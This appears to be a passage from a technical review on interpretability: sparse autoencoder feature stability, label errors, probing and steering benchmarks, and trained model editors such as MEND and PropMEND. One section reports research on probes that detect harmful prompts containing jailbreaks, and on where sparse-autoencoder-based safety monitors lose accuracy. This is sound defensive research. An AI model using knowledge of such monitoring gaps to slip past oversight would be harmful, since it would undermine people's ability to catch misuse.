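Two newer methods also try to remove the incentive to merge features. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) masks tokens during training to break up patterns of co-occurring words, which reduced absorption in both Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. *C²R* (2026) attributes splitting and absorption to penalising each activation separately. It adds a training term for consistency across examples and reports less of both problems without worse reconstruction.

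### Different dictionaries from the same activations

If SAEs uncovered the model's own list of features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one perceptron layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. An algorithm paired the features of the two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible overall, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights. A feature counted as shared if both pairings matched it to the same feature, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This threshold allows the two directions to be up to 46 degrees apart, yet only 42% of features passed. For a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, 30% passed. Even with nine SAEs, about 35% of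 the features in one appeared in none of the others.

Some of the unshared features are easy to interpret. One dictionary had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and a language model could use its description to tell activating passages from others with 86.5% accuracy. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. Anyone who trains only one SAE will miss some interpretable features without knowing it.

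In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) partly defend SAEs. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, and a typical feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure, but the dictionaries were half the size and only the decoder directions had to match. About 52% of features were stable, recurring in at least 95% of runs, while about 10% recurred in at most 5%. Removing these rarely recurring features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Their descriptions were also shallower, with 39% containing the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable features.

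Gerasimov and colleagues attribute the instability to concepts that lie in the same plane, which an SAE can describe with many different sets of directions. They tested this on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but the features they learned for the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable features from different runs covered much the same region of activation space, which is consistent with this explanation. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove every unstable feature has this cause.

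Their comparison on one layer of GPT-2 shows that the training method makes a large difference. HierarchicalTopK in the table is a variant that trains one SAE to work with several numbers of active features.

| SAE type | Active features | Variance explained | Features in at most 5% of runs | Features in at least 95% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
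| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |

The older L1 method is by far the most stable, but it reconstructs worst. More training helps only partly, since the share of unstable features in TopK SAEs levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. A method that did work was to pool the features of several SAEs, drop near-duplicates and start a new SAE from the features that recurred most often. After brief tuning, the new SAE reconstructed nearly as well as a normal one, but this method requires training several SAEs to get one. Similar behaviour does not guarantee the same features, according to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), so checking that two SAEs perform alike cannot replace comparing their features.

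Dictionary size also changes the features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether SAEs find a unique and complete list of features that can't be broken down further. They inserted features from a 1,536-feature GPT-2 dictionary into one with 768. Features unlike anything in the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstruction, because they added information it had been missing. Features with a close counterpart tended to make the reconstruction worse, because they duplicated information already there.

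Larger dictionaries are more complete, but their features aren't necessarily more basic. If the data has three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and shape, while a larger one has room for all nine combinations, such as "blue square". The sparsity penalty favours the combinations. Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. The second SAE split an "Einstein" feature into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

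They recommend trying several sizes and choosing whichever suits the task. That seems right, and the lack of one correct dictionary doesn't make every feature false. But if a dictionary has no feature for deception, we can't conclude that the model doesn't represent deception, because the absence may be due more to the dictionary's size or random seed than to the model.

### Random controls

A good label score would mean little if features from an untrained network could get one too. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the activations. In many settings, the features of these random networks got label scores close to those of the trained models. The gap was wider for small models such as Pythia-70M than for the 6.9-billion-parameter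 model. However, scores fell to near chance when the researchers gave every token a new random starting vector each time it appeared, so the test can produce low scores.

The likely reason is that text already has a lot of structure. A random network still gives the same starting vector to every occurrence of "the", so an SAE can learn an easily described feature for it. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In trained models, features became less tied to single tokens in later layers, but this didn't happen in random ones. The labels for the random networks may well be accurate, but accurate labels are not evidence that the model has learned the concepts.

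Stability across seeds is a better test than label scores. When Gerasimov and colleagues compared trained and random versions of GPT-2, features of the random version could still get high label scores, but few of them recurred across seeds.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept the target model intact and randomised the SAE. They first tested four SAE designs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the right number of features. When all features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them. The other three designs found almost none, though they explained about 67% of the variance. One of these, BatchTopK, which applies the TopK limit to a batch of tokens rather than to each token, found 3 of the 3,200. With a more realistic mix of common and rare features,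 all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features, and the others found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

Then they trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with some parts fixed at or near their random starting values. One baseline fixed the decoder directions, and another fixed the encoder. A third, "soft-frozen" baseline let the decoder directions move, but only while their cosine similarity to their starting values stayed at 0.8 or more. The soft-frozen SAEs came close to ordinary ones on every measure. They explained 79% of the variance instead of 85%, their label scores averaged 0.88 instead of 0.90, and they did as well or better at changing one attribute of a city, such as its country, while keeping the others.

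These results are weaker evidence against SAEs than they first appear. A cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by 37 degrees, so one that started perpendicular to a concept can end up with a similarity of 0.6 to it. After training, such directions are no longer random in any useful sense. The fully frozen baselines explained only about 60% of the variance and scored about 0.6 on the swapping test, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the ordinary SAE.

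Still, a score of 0.6 is high for random directions. The swapping test starts with a training step that selects which features to move, and with tens of thousands to choose from, it can probably find a set of random directions that together encode a city's country. A successful swap is therefore evidence that the selected features have a causal effect as a set, but it doesn't show that the model uses any one of them as a unit. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of current evaluations, not a verdict on SAEs.

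Their artificial features occurred independently of one another, which real concepts don't. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) added correlations and hierarchies and again found that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good features. One design with a more powerful encoder reconstructed better by exploiting the interference between overlapping directions, without learning the true features. This supports Bricken and colleagues' early decision to avoid stronger algorithms.

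Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examines SAEBench, a set of benchmarks for real models, and concludes that researchers should stop using two of its tests, targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal. Matryoshka SAEs had done well at spurious correlation removal, so that result is now weak evidence for them, though the toy-model evidence on absorption doesn't depend on that test.

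### Labels that miss cases

A feature can be sound and still have a bad label. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that the public site Neuronpedia had labelled as web development instructions. Texts written to fit that label didn't activate the feature at all, because it was for the programming language Dart. Another feature, labelled as third-person singular verbs, responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Both labels sound reasonable to someone who sees only a few strong examples. *SAEExplainer* proposes training the labelling model with the feature's actual activations as feedback. Texts written from the trained model's label for the Dart feature activated that feature strongly.

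But when a text fits the label and doesn't activate the feature, the problem may be the feature rather than the label. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested for this by generating texts without using the label. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a feature and asked for 10 similar ones. A feature's *sensitivity* is the share of these new passages that activate it. They tested 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, from a million-feature dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. Of these, 82 activated on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth.

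Human judges checked whether the new passages were just poor imitations. They compared some that had failed to activate a feature with the original examples, without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the failures as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate the feature. The features therefore seem to fail to activate in some cases where they should, and making their labels sound better won't fix that. Absorption is one known cause.

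Only about 6% of the well-labelled features missed half or more of their cases. But the test excluded rare features and those that depend on a long context, which together made up nearly four-fifths of the features sampled from this dictionary. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. Tian and colleagues found the same trend in all seven SAE designs they tested, including Matryoshka.

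Researchers who inspect a dictionary by hand can't easily tell a bad feature from a bad label or a bad score, and they usually have time for only about a hundred features. *DECODE* (2026) is a visual tool for tracing failures to the SAE, the labelling model or the scoring method. It also compares several labels and scores for each feature, since there is no ground truth to check them against.

### Matching the output with the wrong mechanism

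A transcoder's features can be readable and its outputs accurate even though it reaches those outputs in a different way from the model. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, demonstrates this with a layer whose mechanism is known exactly. The layer takes the absolute value of each number in its input:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

A transcoder trained on random inputs learned almost exactly these two features for each number. Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear 5% of the time. The transcoder developed an extra feature that recognised p and produced the whole answer at once. Its features for the first three numbers also changed to stay off when p appeared. The sparsity penalty rewards this for the same reason that it rewards absorption. But the layer handles p like any other input, so only the transcoder has memorised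 it.

The difference shows up near p. Suppose the extra feature has strength ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and adds that amount to each of the first three outputs. At p its strength is 1, and the answer is correct. If x₂ drops to 0.9, the real layer's first three outputs are (1, 0.9, 1), but the extra feature gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), as if x₂ also affected the first and third outputs. A circuit diagram drawn from this transcoder would contain connections that don't exist in the model, and a test on the training data would not reveal the error.

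Olah's proposed repair is to make the transcoder match these local effects as well as the outputs. The Jacobian, J, is the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly, and the extra training term is

‖J_model − J_transcoder‖²

Calculating this in full would take a lot of compute, but small random changes to the input give an estimate with much less. Adding the term removed the memorised feature, though some of the remaining features were still slightly inaccurate.

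Olah asks readers to treat the note as early work and have low confidence in it. Real transcoders have less room to go wrong than the note might suggest, because each has to match the model's true activations after a single step. Matching the Jacobian exactly also may not be desirable in a language model. If each neuron takes part in several overlapping features, some local effects are by-products of superposition that are better left out of an explanation.

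## Do sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods at practical tasks?

Researchers can also judge an SAE's features by whether they help with a practical task. If features are the units the model works with, knowing them should let people detect what the model represents and control what it writes at least as well as cruder tools do. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that if SAEs will one day help with a task as hard as catching a deceptive model, they should already help with some easier task. They wanted to test SAEs on a task that people can describe without mentioning interpretability, and to compare them with good versions of the alternatives.

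An SAE can lose to a simpler method even if its features are real, for instance because the simpler method learned from labelled examples. A single loss is therefore weak evidence that the features aren't real, though a long run of losses is stronger.

### Detecting a concept

The usual tool for detection is a linear probe on the raw activation. An SAE probe is the same kind of classifier, but it uses only the strengths of a few SAE features. Researchers hoped this restriction would help when data is scarce or unreliable, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful concepts is less likely to fit accidental patterns.

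Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAEs on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page. They ran Gemma 2 9B on each text and passed the last token's activation through an SAE. Then they kept the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared this classifier with logistic regression on the raw activation and with four other standard classifiers.

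With so many tasks, SAE probes were bound to win some by luck. The researchers therefore simulated choosing a method before seeing the test data. For each task, they picked the method with the best score on separate validation data and recorded its test score, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. In ordinary conditions, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. Including them brought no average gain when training examples were scarce or when one answer was much more common than the other. Logistic regression also did better than SAE probes on average when some training labels were wrong, and when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts.

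One of these failures occurred because a feature for the phrase "living room" wasn't active on the French phrase at all. Its AUC was 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a random "yes" example a higher score than a random "no" example, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature did respond in several languages, so we can't tell from a feature's label whether it covers a concept or only the English wording.

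Smith and colleagues tested a more practically important task, detecting whether a user's request is harmful. They trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts, some with jailbreaks, which are additions meant to trick a model into complying. The test prompts came from other datasets, used other jailbreaks, and included harmless requests that look harmful, such as asking for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous question. A linear probe had an AUC of 0.999 on the test prompts. No single SAE feature could fit even the training prompts. About 20 features together fit them but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the test prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

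They also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions. The AUC of these probes was lower than that of probes on the real activations, by less than 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt and by 0.048 on new ones. The SAE evidently discarded information that matters mostly for unfamiliar prompts, where it is most important for a safety monitor.

Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes in detecting misuse of biology, using each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 of their tasks, the SAE probes' win rate against last-token probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also use the whole prompt, so much of the apparent advantage had come from the SAE probes using more of the text.

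Sam Marks disagreed with the DeepMind team's reading of its results. He argued that the experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few concepts, and that even a perfect SAE might fail that test. Smith and colleagues partly agree, because "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The objection is a good one against the 20-feature probe, but it doesn't explain the drop in performance from reconstruction, because the probe on the reconstructions could use everything the SAE had kept.

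### Steering the output

The largest comparison for steering is by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*. They sampled 500 concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope features, and had a language model write 72 responses that contained each concept. Together with 72 ordinary responses, these formed the training set for the methods that need one. They then tried to make Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters bring the concept into their answers to unrelated instructions. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for containing the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and being fluent (f), and the overall score was

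score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with two perfect marks and a 1 scores 1.5, while a zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero. This penalizes strong steering, which usually adds the concept but ruins the rest of the answer.

The simplest alternative that also works on activations is difference-in-means. It takes the average activation over texts with a concept, subtracts the average over texts without it, and uses the result as the concept's direction. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single direction to both detect a concept and steer the model. LoRA and LoReFT train adapters.

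| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

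Prompting is hard to beat because developers train these models to follow instructions. Difference-in-means is a fairer comparison, since it only adds a direction to the activations, as the SAE method does. It still did better than the SAE method.

The concepts came from the SAE's own labels, which should have favoured the SAE if the labels were right, but many apparently weren't. When the researchers ignored the labels and used training examples to find the best feature for each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so most of the detection failure was due to bad labels. Steering did not improve, so a feature that reliably indicates a concept may still be a poor way to produce it. Linear probes are a clearer example, with nearly the best detection score but a worse steering score than the SAE. The detection test was also easy, since counting words did almost as well as the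 better methods without looking inside the model.

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, compared SAEs with a different kind of tool. The logit lens applies the model's final step, which turns a vector into scores for every token, to an activation from an earlier layer. The tuned lens first applies a learned linear correction. Both give a list of tokens where an SAE gives a list of features. To compare them, the researchers treated every method as an encoder and a decoder:

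z = f(x), then change one entry of z, then x̂′ = g(z′)

Here x is the activation, f turns it into readable features, and g turns the edited features back into an activation. An SAE already has both f and g. For the lenses, the researchers built g from an approximate inverse of the token-scoring matrix. They tried to get four models to bring up ten simple topics, such as coffee, chess and yoga, when continuing 210 open-ended prompts.

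The logit lens and tuned lens generally succeeded more often than SAEs, probes or steering vectors. When the text stayed about as coherent as normal, the logit lens succeeded around half the time and the tuned lens around 60% of the time. Prompting was better than all of them. With an SAE feature for yoga at its best setting, Gemma 2 wrote that the coolest wildlife it had ever spotted was a yoga class in a tree. The test suits the lenses, because success meant that a particular word appeared, and their features are words. They could not make a model answer in French, for example. Bhalla and colleagues mainly blame bad labels for the SAEs' results. One feature labelled as references to coffee sometimes stood for beans instead.

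Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found that better feature labels help with steering. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions, and looked for SAE features that were active in posts with a given tag and inactive elsewhere. They kept the 50 best matches and used them to steer Gemma 2 9B. On several forums, the average score was about level with the LoRA score from *AxBench*, but below prompting.

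Jørgensen and Hansen call this a partial rebuttal, which is fair. It shows that some SAE features steer well and that Neuronpedia's labels had obscured this. It does not show that SAEs can steer towards whatever concept a user needs, because they kept only the best matches, whereas *AxBench* tested every method on the same concepts. Prompting also scored higher with their labels than with Neuronpedia's, so the new concepts may have been easier. LoRA might also have scored higher on them. They present tuning the steering strength for each feature as a change from *AxBench*, but Wu and colleagues had already tuned it for each concept.

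They also filtered features by "output score", a measure Arad, Mueller and Belinkov proposed in 2025 to predict whether a feature will work well for steering, based on its effect on the next token. Removing this filter made only a modest difference, so most of the gain seems to have come from matching features to tags.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports better steering when several similar features are used together. According to *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), many recent methods choose and weight features by comparing examples with and without the desired behaviour. These methods use the same kind of data as difference-in-means, so they need to outperform that baseline.

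Steering can also have side effects that a test of the target concept would miss. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* describes strengthening features involved in refusing unsafe requests. The model resisted jailbreaks better but performed worse on several general benchmarks, even on safe inputs.

### Finding the variables in a calculation

Steering only requires that a feature can push the output in some direction. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), uses a stricter test, which starts with a hypothesis about the steps a model takes and checks whether a method can find where the model stores one of the intermediate values.

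The hypothesis is that the model carries a one when it adds 17 + 25, because 7 + 5 is more than 9. The sum 30 + 47 has no carry. If a method has found the part of the activation that represents the carry, copying that part from the second sum into the first should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such swaps that produce the predicted answer. For multiple-choice science questions, one of the variables is the position of the correct answer in the list.

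Distributed alignment search learns new directions for each variable. The other methods start from a fixed set of neurons, principal components (the directions in which activations vary most) or SAE features, and training selects which ones to swap.

| Method | Answer position, Gemma 2 2B | Answer position, Llama 3.1 8B | Carry, Gemma 2 2B | Carry, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 76 | 74 | 31 | 54 |
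| Neurons | 63 | 69 | 33 | 47 |
| Principal components | 64 | 72 | 32 | 37 |
| SAE features | 54 | 55 | 32 | 38 |

These figures are averages over layers. Distributed alignment search has an advantage because it can build directions to suit the test. The comparison between neurons and SAE features is more informative, since both used the same selection method and training signal. Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features are no better than neurons, and for answer position the features are 9 to 14 points worse.

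This means that rewriting the activation in the SAE's dictionary made the variable harder to isolate. Single neurons don't necessarily stand for answer positions, because the selection can combine many of them. For Gemma's carry variable, every method scored about a third. The problem may lie more with the hypothesis than with the methods, because the model may not add by carrying a one.

### Finding concepts nobody listed

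After its own results and others like them, the DeepMind team gave SAE research a lower priority and suggested that the field had over-invested in it. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) replied that the tests had measured the wrong thing, because detection and steering both start with a concept that someone has already named. People can collect examples of a named concept and train a direct method, and an SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information about the concept than the original activation did. Unlike a probe, an SAE can produce a list of candidate concepts without anyone specifying them first.

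Peng and colleagues give two main examples. In the first, researchers train an SAE on numerical representations of a set of texts, pick out the features that predict an outcome, and have a language model describe those features. This can suggest, for instance, which themes make readers click on a headline. The second is Anthropic's work tracing which concepts Claude represents while it adds numbers or plans a line of poetry.

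The headline example is evidence that SAEs are useful for studying text. It has little bearing on whether they explain a model, because a feature can predict clicks even if the model that produced the representations never uses it. The Anthropic work is about a model's own computation, but how useful the features are in that work depends on the faithfulness tests described earlier.

Some of the best support for the discovery argument comes from the studies with negative results. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmless from harmful prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences before running the comparison, which presumably helped the linear probe as well. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences but often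 did not match the labels in CoLA, an established grammar dataset. They had three language models vote on 1,000 of its sentences, and the result differed from the original label for 25% of them.

However, SAEs should also be compared with simpler methods when they are used for discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues later found that logistic regression also flagged the mislabelled sentences. In another dataset, an SAE feature led them to notice that AI-written texts usually ended in a full stop, while human ones often ended in a space. They also found this pattern with logistic regression once they checked which tokens it responded to most. An SAE still has the advantage of offering many separate leads, while a probe gives a single direction. In the exchange with Marks, one of the DeepMind researchers compared SAEs to clustering algorithms and said it was still unclear whether they generate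 better hypotheses than methods that don't need access to a model's internals.

Marks thinks that most of the value of interpretability is in cases where people know which concept worries them but have no data that isolates it. He and his colleagues studied a classifier that predicted people's professions from their biographies and relied partly on gender. They reduced this reliance by reading the labels of SAE features and switching off those related to gender, without using any examples that broke the correlation between gender and profession. Deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too. Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought, and he is now less confident that the method will work on more complicated correlations.

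## How does a trained editor change a model?

An SAE learns its features without information about how they affect the target model's output, which may be one reason many of them steer poorly. A trained editor learns from how its changes affect that output. During training, it changes the target model, the changed model produces an output, and training adjusts the editor according to how close that output is to the requested one. Researchers built most editors to correct mistakes or update old facts, not to explain models. An editor helps explain the target model only if its changes also reveal something about it, such as where or in what form the model stores a fact.

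### What an editor learns

An editor is a function g with learned parameters φ. It takes a request, such as a question and a new answer, and outputs a change to the target model's weights θ or to one of its activations h:

θ′ = θ + g(request; φ)  or  h′ = h + g(request; φ)

Training usually changes only φ. Suppose a model from early 2019 answers "Theresa May" to "Who is the prime minister of the UK?", and the request is to change this to "Boris Johnson". Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, use this example to explain what an edit should achieve. The edited model should give the new answer to that question (reliability) and to "Who is the UK PM?" (generality). It should answer unrelated questions, such as which team Messi plays for, as it did before (locality). Their training loss covers all of this:

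loss = 0.1 × (−log p′(new answer | rephrased question)) + KL(p ‖ p′)

Here p and p′ are the output probabilities before and after the edit. The first term is small if the edited model gives the new answer to a rephrased question. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities have moved on an unrelated input. After training on thousands of such requests, the editor can carry out a new one in a single step.

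Ordinary fine-tuning on one question tends to change the model's answer only for that exact wording, or to damage its other answers. The other main alternative to a trained editor is an editing formula, such as ROME or MEMIT.

### Editors that change weights

De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, introduced KnowledgeEditor. A small network reads the question, the old answer and the new one. It then adapts the *gradient*, a matrix that records how much a small change to each weight would affect the model's loss on the new answer:

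ΔW = gate × (scale ⊙ gradient + offset)

The network produces the gate, the scale and the offset, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication of two matrices. In one example, a question-answering model gave the capital of Namibia as "Namibia", and the edit changed the answer to "Windhoek".

On question answering, KnowledgeEditor's edits succeeded 94.7% of the time and left 98.7% of the model's other answers unchanged. Fine-tuning every layer always succeeded but left only 67.6% of other answers unchanged. The editor's training limits how much the model's output probabilities may change on other inputs. When De Cao and colleagues limited the size of the weight change instead, only 46.7% of other answers stayed the same, so a small change to the weights can still change behaviour substantially.

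They also suggest that the editor can serve as a probe. It can change any weight matrix, so the location of its changes might show which parts of the model matter for facts. On average, the changes were concentrated in a few components, which were not the ones with the largest gradients. Most were in the matrices that determine where attention goes, rather than those that determine what information attention brings back. This surprised the researchers, who left investigating it to future work. The pattern shows where changes worked well for this editor, which could differ from where the model stores its facts.

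KnowledgeEditor did not work on larger models. When Mitchell and colleagues tried it on four models with 2.7 to 11 billion parameters, its success rate was between 0% and 4%. Their own editor, MEND, handles these models by using the gradient's simple structure.

A weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million entries, and so does its gradient. Even a simple linear editor that took this gradient as input would need about 137 billion parameters for one matrix. But for a single token, the gradient is always the product of two vectors:

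gradient = δuᵀ

The vector u is the layer's input, and δ records how the loss depends on each number in the layer's output. If u = (1, 2, 0) and δ = (3, −1), the gradient has the rows

(3, 6, 0)

(−1, −2, 0)

Each row is a multiple of u, so the two vectors contain everything in the matrix. The saving is trivial here, but for the larger matrix, 8,192 numbers replace 16.8 million. MEND reads u and δ, outputs altered versions ũ and δ̃, and changes the weights by their product:

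W′ = W − α δ̃ũᵀ

The step size α is also learned. If the request has several tokens, MEND alters each token's pair of vectors separately and adds up the products. MEND's networks initially return their input unchanged, so training begins from ordinary fine-tuning and improves on it. Without this starting point, edit success on a small version of GPT-2 fell from 86% to 27%.

On the four larger models, MEND's edit success was between 81% and 89%, counting both the original requests and rephrasings. On the 11-billion-parameter model, MEND scored 89% and fine-tuning 87%, so Mitchell and colleagues' claim that only MEND effectively edits models of more than 10 billion parameters is too strong. MEND's advantage was much larger on GPT-Neo, where it scored 81% and fine-tuning 55%. MEND could also make multiple edits at once to a small question-answering model, although success fell from 89% with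 25 edits to 67% with 125.

Some edits also change answers that should stay the same. After MEND changed a model's answer for the president of Mexico to Andrés Manuel López Obrador, the model also named him as vice president.

MEND's edits explain very little about the target model. Researchers choose the editable weights in advance, usually in the last few layers, so the location of a change isn't evidence of where the model stores the fact. The altered vectors might be interesting, but Mitchell and colleagues didn't try to interpret them.

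### What later weight editors achieve

MEND learns to edit the original model, but each edit changes that model slightly. *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that such editors tend to fail after about 100 successive edits. Its method, RLEdit, trains the editor on whole sequences of edits. At each step, the loss penalises large weight changes and also covers several of the most recently edited facts, so that the editor learns not to overwrite them. The paper describes this as reinforcement learning, with the negative loss as the reward, but RLEdit still trains the editor by ordinary gradient descent.

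After RLEdit made 8,000 question-answering edits to Llama 3 8B, the model gave the new answer to 89% of the original questions and 87% of rephrased ones. With MEND, both figures were 0%. AlphaEdit, which uses a formula to edit the model, scored 87% and 81% but took about 6 seconds per edit. RLEdit took 0.22 seconds per edit, including the time to train the editor.

Li and colleagues report that RLEdit still works well after more than 20,000 edits. But Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *HiEdit* that, with existing methods, Llama 3 8B begins to lose both general and previously edited knowledge after about 5,000 edits. Their editor has one network that chooses which layers to change for each fact and another that produces the changes. The first network gets a reward when changing only the chosen layers works better than changing all of them. HiEdit improved on RLEdit by an average of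 8.48% while changing half as many layers per edit.

Of these weight editors, HiEdit comes closest to offering an explanation, because it lists layers for each fact. Wang and colleagues designed it around the hypothesis that models store different facts in different layers. Better results don't confirm this hypothesis, since changing fewer layers may do less damage regardless of where the facts are stored.

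A model can also repeat a new fact without being able to use it. Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025) edited Llama 3.2 1B and asked it questions that depended on the new facts. With MEND, the model got 64.5% right when the answer appeared in the fact, but only 8.2% when it didn't, slightly less than the 9.2% it got with no edit. Their method, PropMEND, keeps MEND's design but trains the editor on follow-up questions instead of rephrasings. With PropMEND, the model got 22.4% right when the answer wasn't in the fact, compared with 12.7% for the best other editing method.

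For a more controlled test, Liu and colleagues wrote stories linking invented people and companies to well-known things. In one story, Adam Jacobson was born in the United States, and a follow-up question asks for the currency of the country where he was born. They tested Qwen 2.5 1.5B on entities (such as countries) and relations (such as "currency of") that were either in the editor's training data or new. The table shows the percentage of follow-up questions the model answered correctly.

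| Method | Both familiar | New entities | New relations | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 8.0 | 6.8 | 10.5 | 9.1 |
| Fact stated in the prompt | 63.1 | 59.4 | 58.6 | 51.9 |
| MEND | 12.3 | 9.9 | 11.1 | 10.9 |
| PropMEND | 64.0 | 34.7 | 33.3 | 17.7 |
| PropMEND, larger editor and more training data | 98.5 | 42.2 | 42.9 | 17.8 |

In the last row, an editor about 20 times larger, trained on more than seven times as many examples, was almost perfect on familiar material but showed no improvement when everything was new. It seems to have learned how to insert particular kinds of fact rather than a general way of writing facts into this model. The model could use the new facts fairly well when they were in the prompt.

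Short-answer tests can also miss problems that appear in longer texts. Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, edited facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower and had the models write whole passages about the subject. They trained a language model to rate the passages from 1 to 7. On the chat version of Llama 2 7B, MEND's passages scored 3.1 for reflecting the edit, compared with 5.4 for ROME and 2.2 for the unedited model. For keeping other facts correct, MEND scored 3.4, ROME 1.9 and the unedited model 3.5. MEND seems to have done little damage partly because it changed little. The usual short-answer scores correlated at most 0.17 with how well the passages reflected the edit, and hardly at all with whether other facts stayed correct.

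Learned weight editors remain in use. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) adapts MEND's design to models that process images as well as text, such as Gemma 3. *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (2025) adds a neuron to the target model and generates weights for it. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (November 2026) still used RLEdit as its learned-editor baseline. But these editors compete with methods that need no editor training, such as *UltraEdit* (2025). *FisherEdit* (2026) objects that a learned editor's effectiveness depends on its capacity and its training data. The PropMEND results support the point about training data especially well.

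### REMEDI: from a sentence to a vector

A weight edit affects everything the model does afterwards. An activation edit affects only the text the model is processing, so it can change how the model represents one person in one sentence. *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models* (Hernandez, Li and Andreas, 2023) presents an activation editor called REMEDI. It may well be the sort of system that Belinda Li, the paper's second author, later called a "trained model editor".

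Take the prompt "John went to work at" and the attribute "plays the oboe". The target model first reads the attribute, and REMEDI averages the activations over its tokens to get a vector, h_attr. It then changes the activation at "John" in a single layer:

h′ = h_John + W h_attr + b

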